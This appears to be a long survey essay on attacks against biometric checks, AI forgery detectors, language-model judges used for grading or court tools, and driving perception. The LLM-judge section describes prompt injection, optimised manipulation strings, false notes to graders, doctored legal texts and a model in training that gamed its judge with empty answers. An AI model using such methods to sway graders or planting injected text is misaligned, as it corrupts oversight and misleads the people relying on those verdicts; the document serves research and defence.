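In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) used an image generator to search for faces that resemble as many people as possible. Fewer than ten of these faces matched over 40 per cent of the people in a standard photo collection, on each of three face matchers. An attacker with faces like these would not need to know what the victim looks like.

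The result has not carried over well to newer software. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), Terhörst and colleagues tested the idea on six more recent matchers and larger face collections. Faces built with one matcher and tried on another were accepted about as often as the face of a stranger making no effort to impersonate anyone.

The reason is probably geometric. If a matcher separated people so well that their templates were all at right angles to one another, the squared cosines between any one face and those templates could add up to at most 1. With a threshold of τ = 0.4, a single face could therefore match at most 1/0.4², or six, people. A face can match thousands of people only if the matcher has placed many different people's templates close together, and developers have been reducing that crowding anyway to lower ordinary errors. Defences have improved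 more against this attack than against any other covered here.

### Morphed passport photos

The same geometry helps an attacker who needs one template to match only two people. If their own templates are at right angles, a template halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. A threshold high enough to reject it would probably also reject many honest travellers whose passport photos are several years old.

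*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) described how a criminal could travel on an accomplice's passport. The accomplice, who has no criminal record, applies with a photo that blends both their faces, and the authority issues a genuine passport. The digital signature on the passport's chip is also valid, because the authority signs whatever photo it has accepted.

In a May 2026 talk, reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading developers of face matchers had cut their ordinary miss rates markedly over seven years but had made little or no progress in resisting morphs. Defence therefore depends on separate morph detectors, which come in two kinds.

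A single-photo detector inspects only the submitted picture for traces of blending. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that such detectors generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs when limited to one false alarm per 100 genuine photos. Newer detectors do well on digital files, but some countries still accept paper photos and scan them. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, printed and rescanned 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs, and ran eight detectors on both versions. The average equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of morphs missed equals the share of genuine photos wrongly flagged, rose from 11 to 42 per cent. For one detector it rose from 5 to 78 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The printed morphs still fooled four face matchers.

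All eight detectors were trained only on digital images, and earlier studies found that training on real or simulated prints helps. The experiment therefore measures how detectors perform on prints without such training, not the best a passport office could achieve.

A two-photo detector also uses a trusted live picture, such as one from an airport gate. Jin and colleagues' version blends the passport photo *D* with the live photo *L* to make a third image *R*, and computes

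Δ*s* = cos(*L*, *R*) − cos(*D*, *L*),

where each letter now stands for the photo's template. If *D* shows only the traveller, blending in more of the traveller should change little. If *D* is a morph, *R* moves noticeably closer to the traveller. In the idealised case above, the score would rise from 0.71 to 0.92. An honest traveller with an old or badly lit passport photo also starts from a lower score, so the two cases can overlap.

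One of the leading two-photo detectors in NIST's evaluation now catches about 72 per cent of morphs at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, according to Biometric Update. That is progress, but false alarms would far outnumber correct ones wherever morphs are rare. Nobody knows how common they are. If one passport in 10,000 carried a morph, a million checks would produce 72 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases later.

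Ngan and Grother (2025) wrote in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that authorities can reduce the threat significantly by taking the photo themselves.

### AI-generated identity documents

Remote identity card checks have to detect alterations in an image of the card. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) designed and printed 362 cards for invented identities, using real people's faces. They photographed or scanned the cards, then used AI tools to swap faces or rewrite text in the images, to imitate media injection. They tested four published forgery detectors without retraining them on identity cards. With thresholds chosen to let one forgery in ten through, the detectors rejected about half of the genuine cards.

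In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, Kumar and Ramachandra (2026) tested presentation attacks by printing 140 plastic cards with AI-edited details and photographing each with four devices. They ran nine detectors, including the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on these pictures and 136 pictures of genuine documents. At their default thresholds, the detectors accepted between 24 and 37 per cent of the forgeries (APCER, for the document check alone). When the thresholds were tightened to accept only 1 per cent of forgeries, every detector rejected more than 70 per cent of the genuine documents, too many for a bank to run a service.

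Commercial software may do better. In competitions, detectors trained on companies' private data clearly beat those trained on public data. Privacy law keeps most real documents out of public training sets, and only one of the collections Das and colleagues listed contained material from real identity cards. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that research on detecting AI-generated images has rarely considered documents.

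Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argued that people overestimate the danger of AI-generated identity documents. In his trials, image generators imitated a document's general look but not the fine textures of the printing, special inks and other physical features that a forensic examiner would inspect. The study is qualitative and has no error rates, but its argument is reasonable when an examiner holds the card. It is less reassuring for a bank that receives a compressed phone picture, because blur and glare can hide those features even on a genuine card.

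### Cloned voices

For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), Hong, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set a speaker verification model to accept one stranger in 10,000. It accepted 43, 56 and 83 per cent of the clips made by the three systems.

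Any threshold strict enough to stop most of the clones would also reject many genuine customers. The clones' average similarity to the real speaker was between 0.56 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

These acceptance rates apply to the comparison stage alone, with no liveness check before it. The paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, but the experiment used a research model and did not include a telephone line. So a bank that uses voice login also needs software that can recognise synthetic speech, which Hong and colleagues tested separately.

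### Why detectors fail on new generators

The detector had an equal error rate of 0.8 per cent on speech from the three cloning systems it had trained on, and 24.8 per cent on speech from eight other systems. Changing the language from Chinese to English raised the rate only to between 3 and 5 per cent. The test on unfamiliar systems used only 326 clips, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error.

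Detectors can miss fakes from an unfamiliar generator because of how developers train them. Developers use genuine recordings and fakes from the generators they have, and the model learns whatever features separate the two groups. The easiest feature to learn is often a by-product of one generating method, such as small breaks in the sound wave where software has joined it together. The model can rely on that feature alone without being penalised in training. A generator that works differently does not leave the same trace, so a detector that relies on it classifies the new fakes as genuine.

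Image detectors have the same weakness. Some morph detectors treat low image quality as a sign of blending, but *StableMorph* (2025) presented a method that produces morphs of higher quality than the genuine photos used to make them. Printing and scanning can hide blending traces and add new marks to every photo, including genuine ones. Two-photo detectors are more reliable on unfamiliar morphs, as Ngan and Grother noted, because they mostly compare identities instead of searching for traces.

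Detectors do worse still on material from outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media or that users had sent to a detection service in 2024. It measured the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Compared with earlier benchmarks, this probability was 50 per cent lower for open-source video detectors, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images. A detector that had scored near 1 on the earlier benchmarks would therefore be close to guessing on this material.

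Commercial detectors did better, as did models that the researchers retrained on the new material, but neither was as accurate as forensic analysts. Retraining helps only after developers have collected examples from a new generator. Hong and colleagues estimated that new methods of speech synthesis appear monthly, while retraining takes months or years.

### What an outsider would know

The largest advantage some laboratory attackers have over a fraudster is access to the model itself, which lets them compute which small change to a sample raises the score most. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2020 attack that, with this access, raised the false acceptance rate of older speaker recognition models to nearly 100 per cent. Without it, the attack raised the equal error rate to as much as 50 per cent. The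 two measures differ, so they don't show exactly how much the access helped, but an outsider could still do serious damage by preparing the attack on a similar model.

Researchers can also submit thousands of samples without being locked out. Hong and colleagues report that 83 per cent of clips got through, but a bank would want to know how many customers' accounts an attacker could enter within three tries. The two numbers could differ widely if some voices are easy to clone and others hard. Most of these experiments leave out the rest of the bank's process, such as the record lookup or a confirmation code. They measure how often a fake gets past the model, which is an upper limit on how often the same fake would get past the whole system.

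In other respects, laboratory attacks are easier to defend against than real ones would be. Most of these studies used a fixed set of fakes prepared in advance, whereas a fraudster can learn from each rejection and switch to a newer generator.

### How well people spot the same fakes

Untrained people do poorly at judging the doubtful cases that a bank might send to staff if it distrusts its software. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 observers accepted 68 per cent of the morphed images. In *3D Face Morphing Attacks* (2022), 36 observers correctly identified 58 per cent of ordinary two-dimensional morphs and 56 per cent of genuine photos, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Observers with advanced experience of morphs did best, but average accuracy never exceeded about 63 per cent. An earlier survey, *Face Morphing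 Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), reviewed studies that included trained border guards and concluded that skilled observers fail badly, as unskilled ones do.

Wholly synthetic faces are no easier to detect. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people sorted real faces from generated ones with 48 per cent accuracy. A second group, given training and feedback, reached 59 per cent. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time and recognised a generated voice as generated about 60 per cent of the time. The forensic analysts in Chandra and colleagues' comparison did better, but a bank could hardly have an analyst review every application.

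In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI to change the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. They sent the results to three experienced loan reviewers without mentioning forgery. Of 132 judgements, 14 (10.6 per cent) cited something that the editing had actually changed. That percentage is a rough indication at best, because the study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison. The researchers are affiliated with a company called Scam.ai.

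The reviewers found those 14 forgeries by noticing numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Nobody correctly identified a forgery from its appearance, and some of the visual features that reviewers called suspicious were also in the genuine originals. The researchers knew of mismatched numbers in 101 of the 132 files, so an ordinary program that compared account and taxpayer numbers might have caught far more of these forgeries than the reviewers did, though only until forgers learned to keep the numbers consistent.

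## Experiments on language models that judge, score or summarise cases

AI developers use language models to grade huge numbers of answers to questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model in this role is called an LLM judge, and most experiments on language models as judges concern this kind of grading rather than court cases. Researchers have been attacking LLM judges since at least 2024, and their results are the largest body of evidence on what happens when someone with a stake in the outcome writes the text a model assesses.

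### How researchers count changed verdicts

In the usual experiment, a researcher shows the LLM judge a question and two answers, one known to be worse, and records which answer it prefers. The researcher then adds something to the worse answer that does not improve it, such as a remark that an expert has approved it, and repeats the comparison. If the model chose correctly on *N* pairs the first time and wrongly on *K* of those the second time, the attack success rate is *K*/*N*. In a variant, the model grades one answer at a time, and the researcher counts how often a worthless answer passes.

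Dividing by *N* leaves out the pairs that the model would have got wrong anyway, which separates manipulation from most ordinary error. Some error remains, because a verdict can depend on details that nobody intended to be deceptive. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) changed only the order of the two answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, reversed its verdict on 29 per cent of pairs from a difficult benchmark. GPT-5.6 did so on 10 per cent, or 1.4 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Careful researchers therefore test each pair in both orders. In a court, procedure usually decides which side comes first, so such an order effect would repeatedly favour the same side without anyone cheating.

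### Early attacks: optimised strings and empty answers

*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presented JudgeDeceiver, an attack in which a program searched for a string of 20 tokens that, when added to a bad answer, made the LLM judge as likely as possible to choose that answer. The program used the model's internals to calculate which token substitutions would help. It did not have access to the competing answers, so it tested the string against substitutes written by GPT-3.5.

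On 20 questions, the strings succeeded 88 to 93 per cent of the time against two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. A handwritten sentence praising the bad answer succeeded only about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and some of those successes depended on the order of the answers. On one set of questions, Mistral-7B chose the praised answer in 18.8 per cent of trials, but chose it in both orders for only 0.2 per cent of pairs. Both models are now very old, and a litigant could copy the method only with access to the court's model or a closely related one.

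An attacker does not always need access to the target model. Raina (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that pushed scores to the maximum on models other than the ones used to find them. Models that scored a single text were much easier to fool than models that compared two. If this carries over to courts, a tool that reads the claim and the defence together should be harder to manipulate than one that summarises each document separately.

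Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that an LLM judge can accept answers with no content. They were training a model to solve problems, and the judge was meant to reward it when its answer agreed with a reference solution. The model stopped solving the problems and began producing only openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then tested ten such empty answers, including a colon and a blank space, on a range of LLM judges, using five sets of questions.

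| LLM judge | Empty answers accepted, on average | In the worst combination of answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

All of the models had been given the correct answer. The failure was an ordinary error that became exploitable once somebody knew about it. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed it by retraining two models on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 empty opening sentences labelled as wrong. The retrained models accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the empty answers on average, although none of the test phrases had appeared in the added examples, and they graded ordinary answers about as well as before. Asking a model to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was much less dependable, lowering one model's acceptance rate from 67 to 51 per cent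 but raising another's from 13 to 40 per cent.

### Tests on 2026 models

Recent large models resist the simplest attacks well. Subramanian, of the data company Scale AI, took 300 pairs of answers and added a note to the wrong answer in each, falsely saying that the answer had passed a check against the reference solution. The LLM judges were told to ignore claims about grading. Subramanian also tested four of the judges on altered answers released by earlier researchers. The first row of the table shows the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed, and the other rows show the share of all verdicts that changed.

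| Change to one answer | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Opus 5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False note to the evaluator, on the wrong answer | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Invented book reference, on the wrong answer | 31% | 33% | 29% | 31% |
| Wrong answer made longer | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong answer rewritten in a cheerful tone | 9% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Right answer rewritten in an angry tone | 69% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
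| Right answer rewritten in a sad tone | 79% | 79% | 69% | 58% |

The note often backfired. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75 to 88 per cent with the note, apparently because the model treated it as a sign of a bad answer. Only wrong answers carried the note, so the test does not show whether a similar remark would count against a right one.

The effect of invented references is the most worrying result for courts, because lawyers' documents are full of references and a model without access to a library cannot check them. This effect was about as large for the strongest of the four models as for the weakest.

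Tone had a larger effect but is less useful to an attacker, because a litigant controls only their own tone and making the wrong answer cheerful gained very little. The effect harms people who write angrily, who in court would often be people without a lawyer. Part of it may not be an error, because an angry reply from a chatbot is arguably worse even if its content is right. Length also had little effect here. On another benchmark, though, accuracy was 19 points lower for Haiku and 11 points lower for GPT-5.6 when the wrong answer, rather than the right one, had the more elaborate style.

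Small models did far worse. The false note reversed 77 per cent of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of product that returns only a probability, an option or a score instead of text. The note reversed between 0 and 49 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. Neither a model's accuracy nor being a decision model predicted whether it would resist the note. A court that buys such a tool because it is cheap would need to test that particular model.

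*SLMJury* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model stayed between 89.32 and 89.40 per cent across six personas, such as a strict or a lenient one. However, a persona changes how the model approaches its task and leaves the text it assesses the same, so we can infer little from this result about how the model would handle a dishonest document.

Using several models together makes attacks less likely to succeed, at least with older models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 25 to 46 per cent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, compared with 39 per cent against committees of three different models and 19 per cent against committees of seven. A court using seven models would have to pay for seven readings of each file.

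The low rates in the first row of the table apply to one fixed note. An attacker who could try many versions and keep the best would probably do better, as JudgeDeceiver did against 2024 models.

### Persuasion without new facts

An attacker can also use arguments instead of instructions. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested this on Jev, one of the decision models in Subramanian's comparison. Each case had a fixed record and a question whose correct answer followed from it. The attacker could add up to ten short comments, labelled as coming from outside. A writing model drafted comments that reinterpreted a fact in the record, added a step of reasoning, proposed another interpretation of the test to apply, or argued for a wrong answer. A second model, which was not given the correct answer, rejected any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, claimed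 authority or told Jev what to decide. A program kept the comments that changed Jev's probabilities the most and built on them, using up to 100 queries per case.

The comments reversed 34.7 per cent of Jev's correct decisions and between 47 and 67 per cent of those made by five other decision models. In an earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues, injected instructions steered only 1.8 per cent of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. Instructions planted in the input seldom change Jev's decisions, but claims and arguments often do. Subramanian's results fit this pattern. A fake system command reversed 3 per cent of Jev's correct verdicts, while the note falsely claiming that the answer had passed a check reversed 23 per cent.

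This is the closest published experiment to hostile advocacy, since lawyers write all four kinds of comment every day. It also shows why filtering out hidden instructions would only partly protect a court. Wang and colleagues proposed running the model a second time without the outside comments and holding back any change those comments caused. This defence stopped every attack they replayed. It works for a support desk, where the comments are optional, but a court has to hear the parties' arguments, so it cannot treat the model's output without them as the true decision.

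Three features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it would be in litigation. First, nobody argued for the correct answer, whereas a court hears both sides. Second, the attacker saw Jev's probabilities after each attempt. A litigant would not see them, but one who knew which commercial model the court used could practise on it. Third, many real cases have no single answer that follows from the record, so a changed decision would not always be wrong.

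Other studies of persuasion had similar results. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording raised the scores of incorrect mathematics solutions by up to 8 per cent on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the model about persuasion did not remove the effect. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that LLM judges gave stable verdicts when researchers repeated a question but often reversed a verdict when somebody challenged it, especially if the challenger claimed authority. That could matter for any tool that lets the parties respond to its output, such as the American Arbitration Association's, which invites them to correct its summaries.

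### Doctored statutes and hidden text in legal documents

Fewer experiments use legal material. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the genuine texts of both laws, then with doctored versions. To make the doctored versions, another model changed dates, exceptions or the relation between provisions, or added irrelevant material that suggested a wrong reading. The instructions allowed the tested models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

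| Model | From memory | With genuine texts | With doctored texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. The two larger models scored well below that, which means the doctored texts led them to particular wrong answers, including on questions they could answer from memory. The models that gained most from genuine texts also lost most from doctored ones. Altering only a fifth of the passages reduced accuracy to 36 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model in the table.

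Molfetta and colleagues concluded that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, but their figures support this only for some models. Both GPT-OSS models kept more than half of their medical answers right when given doctored medical texts, but four of the seven models tested scored even lower in medicine than in law.

A lawyer who received a convincing forgery of a regulation and had nothing to compare it with would also answer wrongly. The experiment therefore measures how much a model relies on the text it is given. A court can address this by taking statutes directly from the official database. That would not help when a party misdescribes a case or contract in argument and the tool summarises the description without checking the original.

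There seem to be few experiments that hide an instruction in a brief and measure how it changes a court tool's summary. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which covers PDF files in general, explains that hidden text reaches the model because software usually extracts the words from a file and discards the layout. This removes the evidence that a passage was white on white or lay outside the page, so the passage can look like ordinary text.

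*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a test on a commercial legal product. In December 2025, the security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. A user then asked Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research service vLex, to list the document's quotations. Vincent included the planted text in its reply, and a counterfeit vLex login page appeared over the chat window. Anything typed there would have gone to the attacker. vLex fixed the fault after PromptArmor reported it. The test shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often.

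Some judges have also asked chatbots what a word ordinarily means, and an attacker could influence those answers without filing anything in court. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, one speaker cited research by Google staff in which spending $60 on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in large models' training data. The speaker's main objection to using chatbots this way was that their answers depend on arbitrary design choices. Those choices can cause errors even if nobody tampers with the data.

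### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Human judges can be influenced too, and *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) allows a direct comparison by giving GPT-4o a case that earlier researchers had put to 31 United States federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution. Its four versions paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Comparing rulings across the versions gives separate measures of the effects of sympathy and precedent.

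Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved in much the same way, while the federal judges responded to the portrayal of the defendant rather than to precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges, with little success. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one that applies the legal rule and gives little weight to the human circumstances.

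The human sample was small, with about eight judges for each version if the researchers divided them evenly, and everyone decided the same case. Running GPT-4o many times does not enlarge the AI sample, since every run uses the same model. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises a later paper by the same two researchers, which tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on a traffic accident case. The experiment varied the parties' sympathy, the place of the accident, and whether the law took the form of a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Unlike the judges, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time.

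Whether that makes the model a better judge is a disputed legal question. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) argued that AI should support human judgment and not try to reproduce it in full. The model did, however, resist sympathy better. Lawyers have always tried to make their clients look deserving, and in this experiment that swayed experienced judges but not GPT-4o.

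The experiment does not show that the model would resist a hostile litigant, because the file was honest and neither factor was meant to deceive it. An attacker could choose other factors, and would have a strong reason to misstate precedent because the model's rulings depended strongly on it. The results with invented references and doctored statutes suggest that this could work, although they come from other tasks and mostly from other models.

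A lawyer who discovers what sways a model can use that knowledge in every court that runs the model until somebody notices, whereas knowing what sways a particular judge helps only before that judge.

### Inputs to older risk scores

American courts were using statistical scores to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole long before language models. These scores don't use free text, so an attacker would have to falsify the inputs. The Public Safety Assessment, used for decisions before trial, takes nine items from official records, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. A defendant can do little to change these, but police and prosecutors choose the current charge, which affects the score. The weights are public, so anyone can work out how a false entry would change the result. COMPAS, a commercial product, also uses an interview and a questionnaire with items on friends,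 drug use and attitudes. A defendant can give flattering answers, and the official who completes the form has to use judgement on some items.

A single answer on a risk assessment form can decide the outcome. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, after COMPAS rated him high risk. Rodríguez then found that an official had mistakenly given a wrong answer to one question. A deliberate false answer would have had the same effect and looked identical on the form, which makes such answers hard to count.

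### What a reader might catch

In a benchmark, the LLM judge's verdict is the final result, whereas a court tool usually produces a summary or draft that a person reads before anything happens. If an attack distorts the summary with probability *a* and the reader notices with probability *c*, the distortion reaches the decision with probability *a*(1 − *c*). The reader's vigilance therefore makes little difference when *a* is 0.4 per cent, as for Opus 5.5 and the false note, but a great deal when *a* is nearer a third, as for Jev and the argumentative comments.

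The experiments on LLM judges measure *a* but not *c*. They also count only reversed verdicts, but a summary can do harm in smaller ways, such as giving one side's best argument half a sentence. Omissions are harder to catch than invented statements because the reader has to check the whole document, not just the page a statement supposedly came from.

Legal scholars have given reasons to expect a low *c*. Coan and Surden (2025) warned that decision-makers can easily overlook features of a model's legal analysis because it appears neutral. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argued that courts risk relying on these tools uncritically, and that the way a tool displays its output affects how closely a judge examines it. Their evidence is two published opinions in which federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models about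 the meaning of legal terms. Lee and Wood added that a person who reviews only the output cannot tell whose instructions the model followed.

These arguments about how judges are likely to behave do not show how often a judge would correct a manipulated summary rather than adopt it. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by giving judges the same file with either an honest or a manipulated summary, letting them open the original documents, and comparing the rulings. They would also need a group with no summary, since judges who read everything themselves make mistakes too.

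## Laboratory attacks on driving perception

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres every second, which leaves little time to correct a misread sign, whereas a judge who distrusts an AI summary can stop and read the petition. Many experiments measure only whether an attack fools the model, not how the car would have responded.

### From sensor to brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies, divided driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras record images. Lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, which work better in fog but show less detail. A learned detector turns each image or point cloud into a list of objects, and a tracker links the detections from successive frames, so that a cyclist seen in thirty frames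 counts as one cyclist. The planner uses these objects, a map and the car's position to predict how others will move and choose a path and speed. Control then operates the steering, accelerator and brakes.

Each stage normally treats the previous stage's output as correct, but an error can still be corrected or have no effect on the driving. Data from another sensor may contradict it, the tracker may discard it because it was brief, the map may list a stop sign that the camera missed, or the planner may slow the car for some other reason. Once the plan reaches control, no later software checks it.

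Trackers filter out brief detection errors by requiring several detections before accepting an object and several misses before dropping it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, which accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Another published tracker drops an object after 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, an attacker has to show a phantom object for only 0.2 seconds, but must hide a real one for 0.3 to 2 seconds, depending on the tracker. Requiring more misses makes real objects harder to hide but does little against phantoms.

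### Altered stop signs

The best-known attacks date from 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and co-authors put printed patterns on stop signs. In one outdoor test, a detector missed the altered sign about 63.5 per cent of the time from up to 30 feet away. Wang and colleagues repeated that test, got 61.0 per cent, and then asked whether a car would drive past the sign without stopping.

Researchers tested three published attacks on four detectors by printing full-size signs and filming them from the driver's direction on a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then used the measured detection rates in a simulation of a car with a tracker, planner and controller. None of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

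The table shows why for one of these detectors, YOLO v2. The last column is for an attack that Wang and colleagues redesigned.

| Distance to sign | Unaltered sign detected | With the 2018 attack | With the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 64% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 12% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 0% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all distances, the 2018 attack had a success rate of 71 per cent. But the detector also missed the unaltered sign 66 per cent of the time, because it detected no signs beyond 20 metres. The attack made the most difference within 5 metres, and a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 10 metres to stop. By the time the car was within 5 metres, the tracker had recorded the sign and the car was already braking.

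Part of the failure comes from geometry. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with width *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at constant speed *v* and the camera takes η frames a second, it captures η*Lf*/(*vs*²) frames per unit of apparent width. It therefore takes about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels wide as near 100. Earlier researchers had designed their patterns as if all sizes were equally common. They had also filmed while moving straight towards the sign, but a real sign stands at the roadside, so the viewing angle changes as the car approaches.

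When Wang and colleagues corrected for this and focused on the distances that determine whether the car stops, the average rate at which it ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70 per cent. With YOLO v2 at 25 miles per hour, the car ran the sign every time. The original attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly designed and partly because the rest of the car was robust.

Even the original result of zero violations depended on the car's settings. When the car braked more gently, and so had to detect the sign earlier, one of the unmodified attacks caused violations in up to half the runs at 35 miles per hour. In a separate test, the simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt in 47 per cent of runs with the original pattern and 82 per cent with a redesigned one.

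The simulation probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on the road. It dropped detections at random, frame by frame, but real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, and runs of misses defeat a tracker. The simulation made the attack easier in other ways, because all the filming took place on sunny days and the car had only a camera to find the sign. Many cars also have a map, and some on sale keep a sign in memory after it leaves view.

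Lane keeping is easier to disturb, because a misread lane marking can directly affect the steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer the vehicle out of its lane before a driver could react.

### Phantom objects, wrong distances and slow detectors

A camera records a flat image, so a picture of an obstacle can look like a real one. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used distorted pictures that look like solid objects only from a particular viewpoint, such as an approaching car's. They tested the pictures in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, at various speeds and in different weather and light. A picture that works from one viewpoint needs to stay effective for only a few frames to get past a tracker like Apollo's.

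Some cars estimate distance from a single camera to save the cost of lidar or radar. *π-Jack* presents an attack on the perspective cues this software relies on. The attack needs no access to the model's internals, and it increased the average error in estimated distance by more than 14 metres. In a simulation of the complete driving system, it led to bad lane changes, sudden braking and collisions. An error of 14 metres is about the stopping distance at 30 miles per hour in Wang and colleagues' simulation.

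An attack can also delay correct detections. In work listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of an academic conference on vehicle security, Xia, Gao and Shi made detectors process large numbers of phantom objects while still finding the real ones. The detectors then ran too slowly for real-time use. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 7 metres during a half-second delay. This attack is hard to notice because the detectors still report the real objects.

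### False, missing and displaced lidar points

Lidar measures distance directly, so a flat picture does not fool it, but an attacker can interfere with the returning light it relies on. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes how researchers from Florida, Michigan and Japan aimed precisely timed laser light at an approaching car's lidar. The sensor then discarded genuine data, leaving a blind spot large enough to hide a moving pedestrian. The researchers also provided fixes. A better sensor may be able to reject the attacker's light because it does not come from the lidar itself.

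In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) studied how mirrors can deceive lidar. A mirror can send the sensor's pulses to a real object elsewhere, so that an obstacle seems to appear in empty space, or deflect them so that a real obstacle returns no echo. A lidar that authenticated every pulse would still accept these echoes, because the pulses are its own. According to the abstract that USENIX published in 2026, they traced the effects through a complete vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Small, cheap mirrors were enough to produce phantom obstacles, which the software classified as vehicles 74 per cent of the time. The car made emergency stops, which could lead to collisions with following traffic.

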